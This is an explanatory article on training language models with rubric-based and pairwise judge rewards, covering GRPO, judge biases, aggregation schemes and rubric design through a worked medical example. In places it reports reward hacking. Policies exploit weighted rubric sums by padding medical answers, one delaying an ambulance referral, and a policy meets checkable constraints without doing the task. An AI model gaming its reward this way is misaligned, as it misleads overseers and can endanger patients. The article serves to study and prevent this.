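# Rubric and Pairwise Bradley–Terry Rewards for Training Language Models on Open-Ended Tasks

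## Why do open-ended tasks need a different kind of reward?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score for how good it was, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers apply this to large language models after the models have learned to continue text and then to answer questions. When the task is a sum, a short program can produce the score by comparing the answer with the known result. Nobody can write such a program for an essay, a piece of advice or a long report, so developers have turned to a second language model to score the answers. The second model either marks each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, or compares answers two at a time. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests, can turn these comparisons into scores.

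A patient might write, "I have taken ibuprofen every day for two weeks for my back, and now my stomach burns. Should I stop?" Doctors could write a good reply in many ways, but each would explain that ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining, advise the patient to stop and speak to a doctor or pharmacist, ask about other medicines, and name the signs of bleeding, such as black stools, that need urgent care.

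### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. Given a prompt $x$, it computes probabilities for the next word or word piece, draws one at random, and repeats this until it has a complete *response* $y$. Two runs on the patient's question can therefore give different replies. For an agent that searches the web or plans a trip, the response is the whole sequence of its actions. The *reward* $r(x,y)$ is one number for the complete response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how much this simplifies classical reinforcement learning, where each action changes the situation the learner faces next. In the usual set-up for language models, the prompt stays fixed and the whole response counts as a single action.

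Training moves $\theta$ a small step along the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make response $y$ more probable. The *advantage* $A$ sets the size and sign of the step. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu et al., 2025) uses the simplest form of the formula, with the reward itself in place of $A$. When rewards are between 0 and 1, this form pushes up the probability of every sampled response, with a smaller push for worse ones, so the difference between good and bad responses emerges only over many samples. Measuring each reward against a baseline removes much of this sampling noise.

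Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from the policy's own samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to save memory and computation, because the older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network of about the policy's size to estimate the baseline. GRPO samples a *group* of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them all and subtracts the group's mean:

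$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which has side effects. Suppose four replies to the patient receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Without that division, their advantages are their differences from the mean of 0.6, which are +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The update makes the first reply more probable, leaves the second alone and makes the other two less probable. Groups are larger in practice, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

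GRPO uses only the differences in reward between replies in the same group. Adding 0.2 to every reply's score changes nothing. If all four replies get the same score, all four advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Partial ties remove some of the signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of eight responses in which six score 0.8, so the reward cannot separate 15 of the 28 possible pairs. A reward for GRPO has to distinguish between replies that the same policy wrote to the same question, and these tend to be similar.

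A further term holds the policy near its starting point. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities have come apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and Su and colleagues to 0.01. The penalty exists because a reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that drifts far enough can find text that scores high and serves nobody, a failure known as reward hacking.

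### What a program can check

A *verifiable reward* comes from a program. In mathematics the program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. In coding it runs the response against unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour. The reward is usually 1 or 0 and takes very little compute.

Rule-based checkers make mistakes even on mathematics problems. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones on model answers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers. Fixed rules have trouble matching equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90°. On general science questions, the checkers recognised fewer than 60% of the correct answers. When a checker rejects a correct response during training, the update makes that response less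 likely. Using a small language model to recheck every rejected answer raised the trained policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

Other audits also find that checkers reject correct answers, but the error rate varies widely and depends heavily on the software. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes two such audits. In one, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. In the other, four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically identical rewrites. Some apparent rejections are actually crashes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a checker that returned a verdict on only 87.3% of its inputs, though all of those verdicts were correct. Unit tests mostly make the opposite error, passing faulty programs.

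*TinyV* (2025) traces the false rejections mainly to natural language in the response or the answer key. Rules do worse when more of the answer is in words, and many exam answers consist of words. Su and colleagues examined a large collection of real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions from many college subjects had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. The reference answers in their school mathematics data averaged 34 to 54 words, compared with about one word in the standard mathematics benchmarks.

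A language model can grade many of these cases if an expert has written a reference answer. Su and colleagues had two models separately judge whether each response matched the reference, and the models agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.86). Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with experts, but it suggests that matching a response to a known answer is fairly easy.

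The patient's question falls outside all of this because it is an *open-ended task*, meaning that many replies are acceptable and no program can tell which ones. One doctor's reply could serve as a reference, but another excellent reply might start with the warning signs, ask the patient two questions, and share hardly a sentence with it. A program could search for the phrase "black stools", but it would then pass a reply that calls black stools harmless. A reply can also be accurate but frightening, or kind but dangerously incomplete, and a single right-or-wrong score can't capture these differences.

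### A language model as judge

People often score replies for evaluation, but training needs too many scores for people to provide them all. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on about 20,000 medical prompts with 16 responses to each, so one pass through the data required about 320,000 scores. Lambert estimates that a preference label costs a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a strong language model. At those rates, the pass would cost over $300,000 with people and under $3,200 with a model.

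The language model that scores responses is called the *judge*. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes two basic formats for it. In *pointwise scoring*, the judge receives the prompt and one response and returns a number, perhaps from 1 to 5. In *pairwise comparison*, it receives the prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Either format can include a reference answer, and developers commonly ask the judge to write an explanation before its verdict, which Wolfe says improves accuracy. Pointwise scores fit the training loop directly because GRPO needs one number per response. Comparisons must first be converted into numbers, and the number of pairs grows quickly with group size, reaching 120 for a group of 16 responses.

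Language-model judges are good enough to be useful. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) recounts that on MT-Bench, the early benchmark that popularised using language models as judges, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. That figure comes from a fixed set of answers. Judging is harder during training, because the policy changes in response to whatever the judges reward.

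### The trouble with "rate this from 1 to 10"

A simple way to use a judge is to show it the patient's question and a reply, ask for a rating from 1 to 10, and train on the rating. Gunjal and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model, training it on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and testing it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when the judge saw only the question and reply, 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric written for each prompt. The test somewhat favors rubrics because HealthBench itself grades with rubrics that physicians wrote. Still, the comparison is useful because the judges in the first and last runs both gave a single rating from 1 to 10, but only the last had a list of what to look for.

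Without such a list, the instruction doesn't establish whether a reply that gives sound advice but omits the signs of bleeding deserves a 5 or an 8, so the score depends on the judge and the wording of the request. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of judges on research-level mathematics, found that rewording the prompt shifted the level of the scores but had little effect on their order, with rank correlations above 0.9. Those scores were averages over 64 calls per solution, far more than is usually practical in a training run, but the result still gives some reason to trust a judge's ordering more than its scores.

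Scores can also bunch together, depending on the judge model. In the same study, ratings from Qwen judges clustered near 10, while those from GPT-OSS judges spread across the scale. *QUEST* (2026), a project to train research agents, found bunching even with a rubric: roughly half of all scores were about 1, the maximum. The paper suggests that the judge may have been generous because it had nothing to compare each report with, but it did not test this explanation separately. The first attempted fix was to have the judge compare each report with one from a stronger model, but the policy lost nearly every time, so the scores bunched at zero instead.

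Scores bunch together more as training succeeds, because a better policy writes more uniformly good replies. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a group of agent responses whose pointwise scores all fell between roughly 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge scored the same responses repeatedly, the scores of a single response varied about as much between rounds as the scores of different responses varied within a round. An advantage computed from such scores is largely noise. This evidence comes from one example query in a paper that proposes comparing responses as the solution, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

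Length and style also affect the verdict. Soumik gave five judges from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call a tie. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. People preferred markdown less strongly. On a small sample of 30 pairs, two annotators chose it 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. On length, Llama and both Gemini models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists another bias from earlier work, judges' preference for text they wrote themselves.

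Soumik's numbers come from pairwise verdicts, so comparing responses does not avoid these biases, and earlier studies had found the preference for length in both formats. The biases compound during training. If one of the four replies to the patient breaks the same advice into bullet points and the judge adds a point for it, that reply scores above the group's mean, and the next version of the policy writes more bullet points.

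### From human preferences to rubrics

Comparisons are the older idea. Lambert dates the modern line of work to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues had people watch pairs of short clips of a program playing Atari games and pick the better one. They used these choices to train a *learned reward model*, a network that scores any new attempt, and then used reinforcement learning to train the program to score higher. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, to summarising texts soon after, and to following instructions in general in 2022, with OpenAI's InstructGPT. ChatGPT was trained in nearly the same way. Also in 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced part of the human labour with a language model that chose the better of two answers according to a written principle. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats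 those principles as forerunners of today's rubrics.

Learned reward models work for any task on which people can state a preference, including the patient's question. But they need many comparisons, and they tend to learn to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. Each comparison also combines accuracy, tone and completeness into a single choice, so developers cannot easily specify which of these they want more of.

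Verifiable rewards avoided these problems on tasks where a program can check the answer. The Allen Institute for AI named the approach in its Tülu 3 project in autumn 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its reasoning model R1 in early 2025. Models improved quickly at mathematics and code. The contrast with tasks where no program can settle correctness exposed what *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a verification gap.

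Two approaches to filling that gap emerged in 2025. One based the reward on the kind of detailed rubrics that benchmarks such as HealthBench had begun to use for grading, as Gunjal and colleagues did in medicine and science. The other returned to comparisons, this time with a language model judging the policy's responses during training. Writing-Zero, an early system for creative writing, compared each text with a randomly chosen reference and recorded only a win or a loss. In January 2026, *ArenaRL* extended the idea to agents, using tournaments within each group. The two approaches can be combined, since a judge may consult a rubric while comparing responses, but in September 2026 *RankBuffer* (2026) observed that the recent methods with a rubric for each query still scored every response separately.

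## How does a rubric turn a response into a number?

A rubric replaces one hard question, how good a reply is, with several easier ones, such as whether the reply tells a patient to stop taking ibuprofen. Developers then turn the judge's answers into a single reward, either by adding them up with a formula or by letting the judge weigh them. This choice affects what the policy learns.

### What a rubric contains

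A rubric is a list of criteria, each a short description of something to look for in a response, with a weight for its importance. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each prompt, with 7.5 criteria on average, and sort the criteria into four categories. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks without which the response fails. Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness, Optional criteria cover helpful extras, and Pitfall criteria cover common mistakes.

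A good criterion is self-contained, meaning the judge can check it without outside knowledge. For a medical prompt about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, a criterion such as "recommends a safe dose" would leave the judge to work out the dose. The actual criterion requires a recommendation of about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, which even a weak judge can look for. For questions about images, *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria complete enough that the judge doesn't need to see the image.

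A rubric for the patient with the burning stomach might have one criterion of each kind. The weights here are the ones Gunjal and colleagues used in training.

| Category | Weight | Criterion | Reward if only this criterion fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | Tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen and speak to a doctor or pharmacist | 0.655 |
| Important | 0.7 | Names black stools as a sign of bleeding that needs urgent care | 0.759 |
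| Optional | 0.3 | Suggests another way to ease the back pain, such as heat | 0.897 |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | Avoids recommending a similar drug, such as naproxen | 0.690 |

A pitfall in a rubric can describe avoiding a mistake, so that a good reply earns its weight, or describe the mistake itself, so that a reply loses points when the judge finds it. Mixing the two conventions reverses the reward. In the published science data of Gunjal and colleagues, one pitfall is worded as a requirement that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility, yet its weight is −1. Under a literal reading, a correct answer would lose a point. For training, Gunjal and colleagues worded pitfalls positively and gave them a positive weight. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reused the science data and likewise turned the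 negative weights into credit for avoiding the mistake.

Criteria can be yes-or-no questions, ordered scales or unordered categories, and *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) supports all three. The paper tested a Gemini 3 Flash judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with ordered scales. Most of its errors on those scales were by a single step. Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for such small errors, but the test included only one, which is too few to show that they are generally more reliable.

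### Adding up the verdicts

In *explicit aggregation*, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as satisfied and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

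The weights in the table add up to 2.9. A reply that misses only the Optional criterion gets a reward of 2.6/2.9 = 0.897. A reply that misses only the Essential criterion still gets 1.9/2.9 = 0.655, even though it doesn't tell the patient to stop taking the drug that is probably causing the pain. A reply that gives this advice but omits both the sign of bleeding and the suggestion about heat also gets 0.655, because the weights of those two criteria add up to 1.0, the same as the Essential criterion's weight. Few doctors would consider these two replies equally good.

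GRPO can make this worse. If the other replies in the group average less than 0.655, the reply that leaves the patient on ibuprofen gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely.

HealthBench, the medical benchmark from OpenAI, scores responses in a similar way. It has 5,000 conversations, with about 11 criteria each on average. A model, GPT-4.1 in the standard set-up, checks each criterion. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, adapt HealthBench's scoring into a training reward and clip each response's score to between 0 and 1:

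$$S = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_j p_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}\right)$$

The points $p_j$ are negative for undesirable behaviour, so a response that shows it loses points. Awarding points for avoiding that behaviour instead would rank the replies to a prompt the same way before clipping, because it would shift and rescale all their scores in the same way. The rankings can differ after clipping, which raises every negative score to 0 and so ties those replies. If avoidance earned points, an empty reply to the patient would score 0.9/2.9 = 0.310, because it recommends no drug.

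Checking each criterion in a separate call is slow. With 16 responses and 7.5 criteria, each prompt requires 120 calls to the judge. Ye and colleagues used only four responses per prompt and still spent 70% to 80% of each training step computing rewards. Rao and Callison-Burch nevertheless recommend separate calls, because when a judge sees several criteria at once, its verdict on one can influence its verdicts on the others. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) compromises by having the judge read the whole rubric in one call but return a separate score for each criterion.

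### Letting the judge weigh the criteria

In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the prompt, the response and the entire rubric, and returns one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. The judge gets the category labels but no formula for combining the criteria, so it can give a 3 to a response that lacks the Essential advice, whatever else the response contains. This takes one judge call per response, but the developer cannot see which criteria the response failed or how much each failure lowered the rating.

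Gunjal and colleagues compared the two methods in their main experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on medical and science prompts separately, with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used HealthBench to test the medical training and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, to test the science training. There were three baselines. Two were the ratings without a rubric, one with a reference answer and one without. The third was a weighted sum over four generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, which were the same for every prompt.

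Implicit aggregation did best overall, ahead of explicit aggregation. It beat ratings made without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. It also consistently beat ratings made with a reference answer, but by a small margin. This second comparison is arguably fairer, because the language models that wrote the rubrics also had the reference answers. The generic criteria did poorly because they missed what each prompt required.

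The exact weights seem to have mattered little. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts, the full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%. Removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Covering more aspects of a good response apparently helped more than ranking them precisely.

Rubrics also made a weak judge more useful. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge during training, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without, a gain of 4.7 points. The gain was 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge, 0.8 points with a 32-billion-parameter one and 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, so it did not shrink steadily as judges grew.

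### What later experiments confirmed and changed

These are 2025 results from one small policy, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both training and the main tests. Later experiments confirmed that rubric rewards raise rubric scores, including with larger policies and different judges. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested it on the 1,000 hardest ones, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model's score rose from 0.147 to 0.446 when a fixed copy of the model judged the training responses, and to 0.500 when the model being trained judged its own. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer and less clear.

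*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether the weighted sum itself causes problems by training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measuring the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, the kind of score the model was trained to raise. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long, and one advised calling an ambulance only after more than 2,000 characters.

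The reward gave the policy little incentive to improve its answers. The experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Mentioning one more specific item, without analysis, raised it by 7.3 points. Meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a hard one, and policies learn to exploit this weakness.

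Changing the aggregation helped even when the wording of the criteria stayed the same. Grouping related criteria and giving credit only when a whole group passed recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which supports Gunjal and colleagues' finding that implicit aggregation works better. The paper's own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It reached 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage. The untrained model still scored much higher on appropriateness, at 54.1, although its cautious answers met fewer of the other criteria.

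The damage was clearest in medicine, so a rising HealthBench score is weak evidence that medical advice has improved. But when judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the policies trained on weighted sums to the untrained model in writing and dialogue, and disagreed with each other in science, so the experiment does not show that weighted sums fail everywhere.

### Scores between pass and fail

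A yes-or-no verdict discards what the judge's probabilities reveal about its confidence. One reply might say "go to hospital if your stools turn black", and another "watch for changes in your stools". A lenient judge could pass both. To get a soft score, developers read the probabilities that the judge assigns to the words "Yes" and "No" as its next output:

$$c_j = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

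If the formula gives 0.98 for the clear warning and 0.55 for the vague one, the Important criterion separates the two replies' scores by 0.7 × 0.43 / 2.9, or about 0.10. With yes-or-no verdicts, the replies would tie. *SERPO* (2026) uses this formula to avoid such ties, and takes the probabilities after the judge has finished reasoning.

In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much information yes-or-no verdicts lose. Using a dataset with four responses to each prompt and six criteria, they counted how often the total reward ranked all four responses correctly. With Mistral-7B as the judge, yes-or-no verdicts gave the correct ranking for 31.4% of prompts, and probabilities for 74.6%. The difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" did slightly better, at 75.3%, because confident probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. A perfect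 judge's yes-or-no verdicts would have ranked every group correctly, so the soft scores help by partly making up for the judge's mistakes.

They also make the stated weights less meaningful. Suppose a judge's raw score rises by 20 when a reply mentions black stools but by only 5 when a reply is clearly written. With equal weights, the first criterion moves the total four times as much. Fan and colleagues call this rise the criterion's reward gain, and its effective weight is the stated weight times the gain. Equalising the gains reduced the share of correct rankings from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the true labels to do it. This is partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion. Their method instead limits extreme scores, using limits estimated from each group of responses.

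*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the fixed sum with a model from educational testing, in which each exam question has a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. A small network predicts both numbers for each criterion, and the reward is an estimate of the response's overall quality based on which criteria it passes and fails. Across four test sets, this method scored 1.7 points higher than standard GRPO. When it used only the most informative half of the criteria, it scored within 0.1 points of standard GRPO with every criterion judged, so it can also reduce the number of judge calls.

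Some judges' internal activations contain information that their "Yes" and "No" probabilities miss. Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. On science rubrics, the probe's agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts (macro-F1, from 0 to 1) was 0.835, compared with 0.449 for the judge's probabilities and 0.443 for its written verdicts. Used as a training reward, the probe raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge as the reward, the policy reached 0.594, and judging took more than ten times as long. The probe had the advantage of being trained on GPT-4o's labels, so the comparison does not show that small judges are better in general.

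### When one criterion depends on another

Some criteria should earn full credit only if another criterion is met. Suggesting heat for the back pain is of little use if the reply never tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents these dependencies as a graph. Before training, a language model takes each prompt and its rubric and links prerequisites to the criteria that depend on them. Each link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the prerequisite determines whether the dependent criterion applies at all.

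The method works through the graph from prerequisites to dependents and adjusts each criterion's soft score $p_i$:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

$\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of prerequisites of criterion $i$, and $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted score of prerequisite $j$. The factor for prerequisite $j$ is 1 if it certainly holds, which leaves the score of criterion $i$ unchanged, and $\lambda_{ji}$ if it certainly fails. The adjusted scores then go into the usual weighted sum.

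Suppose the reply to the patient misses only the Essential criterion. Suppose also that the suggestion about heat depends strongly on that criterion, while the sign of bleeding depends on it weakly because a patient who stays on the drug can still use the warning. The reward is then (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.476, compared with 0.655 without the dependencies. A hard gate, which removes all credit from both dependent criteria, would reduce the reward to 0.310.

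Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each kind of reward and tested it on 500 HealthBench conversations. The plain weighted sum scored 56.7, hard gates 54.6 and the graph 62.9. A graph with randomly rearranged links scored 55.8, so the gain came from the actual dependencies. Adding the graph to Gunjal and colleagues' explicit method raised its score from 49.5 to 55.0. Writing each condition into the text of the dependent criterion, without a graph, gave part of the benefit, raising the average over three benchmarks from 66.4 to 69.9, compared with 72.6 for the graph.

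Hard gates did worse than the plain sum in Lv and colleagues' experiment, but strict grouping did better than the plain sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The two experiments grouped criteria differently and measured different things. Lv and colleagues report rubric scores, which a weighted sum can raise through easy points, while the benefit of strict grouping appeared on criteria not used in training. Lv and colleagues also had people judge which response in each of 250 pairs better fit the rubric, and the graph's responses won 72.9% of the comparisons that were not ties. Those people did not judge whether the medical advice was right.

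### All or nothing

The strictest rule gives a reward of 1 if a response satisfies every criterion and 0 otherwise. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with partial credit when training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. A response passes its test only if it meets every instruction. The model's success rate was 51.4% before training, 53.6% after training on the fraction of criteria satisfied, and 58.1% after all-or-nothing training. The paper reports that a half-and-half mixture of the two rewards scored in between, but the mixture's three category scores average 52.8%, below both alternatives.

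The all-or-nothing reward had the advantage of matching the test's own scoring rule. It also did not win on conversations where the model had to remember earlier instructions, scoring 56.4% to partial credit's 64.4%.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar finding for a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters. Part of Beam's training used writing, planning and summarising prompts with about 22 criteria each, and a response earned a reward only if it passed every required criterion. Reflection found that this rule led to more responses that fully succeeded than averaging the criteria or mixing the two rewards, but the report gives no scores for the comparison. The company used the same rule for instructions that change during a conversation. For constraints that a program can check, such as length or forbidden words, a response had to pass both the program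 and a judge, because a policy trained against only the program learned to satisfy the constraint without doing the task.

Surprisingly, an all-or-nothing reward works with 22 criteria. If a policy passes each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 10% of its responses are perfect, and 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one perfect response. At 80% per criterion, fewer than 1% of responses are perfect, and 89% of groups contain none. Every response in such a group gets zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. All-or-nothing rewards therefore suit a policy that is already close to passing every criterion, and Beam could follow instructions before this training began.

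Judging errors cause a second problem. One wrong verdict on 22 equally weighted criteria shifts an average by less than 0.05, but it can turn an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0. This counts against the suggestion by He et al. that partial credit may be noisier because each verdict can be wrong. If a judge were right 95% of the time on each criterion, with independent errors, about two-thirds of perfect responses would get an all-or-nothing reward of 0. Real errors probably cluster, which would make this less severe.

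Partial credit avoids both problems because it can still rank imperfect responses. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes this a design rule for GRPO, saying that the reward should differ whenever responses differ in quality and should not reduce partial credit to a pass or fail. Whether all-or-nothing scoring is suitable also depends on the criteria. In an instruction-following task, the user has asked for every item on the list, but in the patient's rubric, an all-or-nothing reward would give the same zero to the reply that omits heat and the one that omits the advice to stop taking ibuprofen.

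Several projects therefore apply the strict rule only to the criteria that matter most. Tian and colleagues give weighted partial credit but cancel it if the judge confirms a pitfall. Mind2Web 2, a benchmark for web-search agents, gives no credit unless all critical criteria pass, and then averages the others. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint slides, found that this rule often gave zero to attempts that had made real progress. It instead gives proportional credit for critical criteria and deducts at most 0.3 for failures on the others.

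## Who should write the rubric, and should it change during training?

Writing a criterion such as "names black stools as a sign of bleeding" requires medical knowledge. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but few developers can pay experts to write a rubric for every training prompt. Most use a language model instead, sometimes giving it a reference answer. Because the policy improves during training, a rubric that separates its better replies from its worse ones at the start may later give them all full marks.

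### Experts, reference answers and unaided models

Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics from different sources in their HealthBench experiment. The policy scored 34.8% when trained with physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics from a model that saw a reference answer, and 32.0% with rubrics from a model that did not. Chance could explain the 1.1-point gap between the first two scores, since another run, apparently with the same set-up as the 35.9% one, scored 37.2%.

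The reference answer seems to help about as much as the rubric does, since ratings with a reference but no rubric led to a score of 31.7%. Having a stronger model write the rubric can partly make up for a missing reference. In a related test without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, while five other models' rubrics led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit from having humans write the rubrics. The study collected human-written rubrics for 1,500 everyday prompts and 1,864 science and mathematics problems, averaging 10.4 and 18.0 criteria respectively. Policies trained on these rubrics beat policies trained on rubrics written by o3-mini on seven of nine measures. Some of those measures used rubrics from the same human annotators, which favours the policies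 trained on human-written rubrics. But those policies also had a higher win rate (46.4% against 39.5%) on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers.

Using one rubric for every prompt takes the least work, but Gunjal and colleagues' generic criteria did worse because they missed what each prompt required. For example, "Fully answers all essential parts of the question" does not specify that a reply to the patient must name the signs of bleeding. Replies from the same policy are also likely to pass or fail such broad criteria together, which leaves little difference in reward for GRPO to use.

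Generic criteria may still be a useful supplement. When Rezaei and colleagues added a fixed set of them to the human rubrics, the policy's rubric score on everyday prompts fell from 61.0 to 59.4, but its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 52.4% to 53.8%.

### Separating excellent responses from good ones

An accurate rubric can still be too easy. If it lists only what any competent response contains, a good response and an excellent one both get full marks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that reward errors among the highest-scoring responses cause most of the harm in training.

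Their argument starts from the usual training objective, the reward minus a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Training multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of a response with a reward of 0.9 relative to one with a reward of 0.5 grows by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55.

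To study errors, Zhang and colleagues let true quality run evenly from 0, for the starting model's worst responses, to 1, for its best. The reward has the same even spread but may put the responses in the wrong order. Average true quality after training is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of the responses that receive reward $u$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tenth of responses with the highest rewards carries 63% of the weight in this average, and the bottom half carries less than 1%. A correct ranking raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. Reversing the order of the worst half still gives 0.90, but reversing the order of the best half gives only 0.60. The policy drifts equally far from the starting model in all three cases, so the KL penalty does not distinguish between them.

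The calculation describes a policy trained to the optimum, which real runs may not reach. It also implies that wrongly ranking a bad reply at the top does great harm. A rubric therefore has to keep bad replies out of the top as well as rank the excellent ones.

Zhang and colleagues look for the missing criteria in pairs of strong responses:

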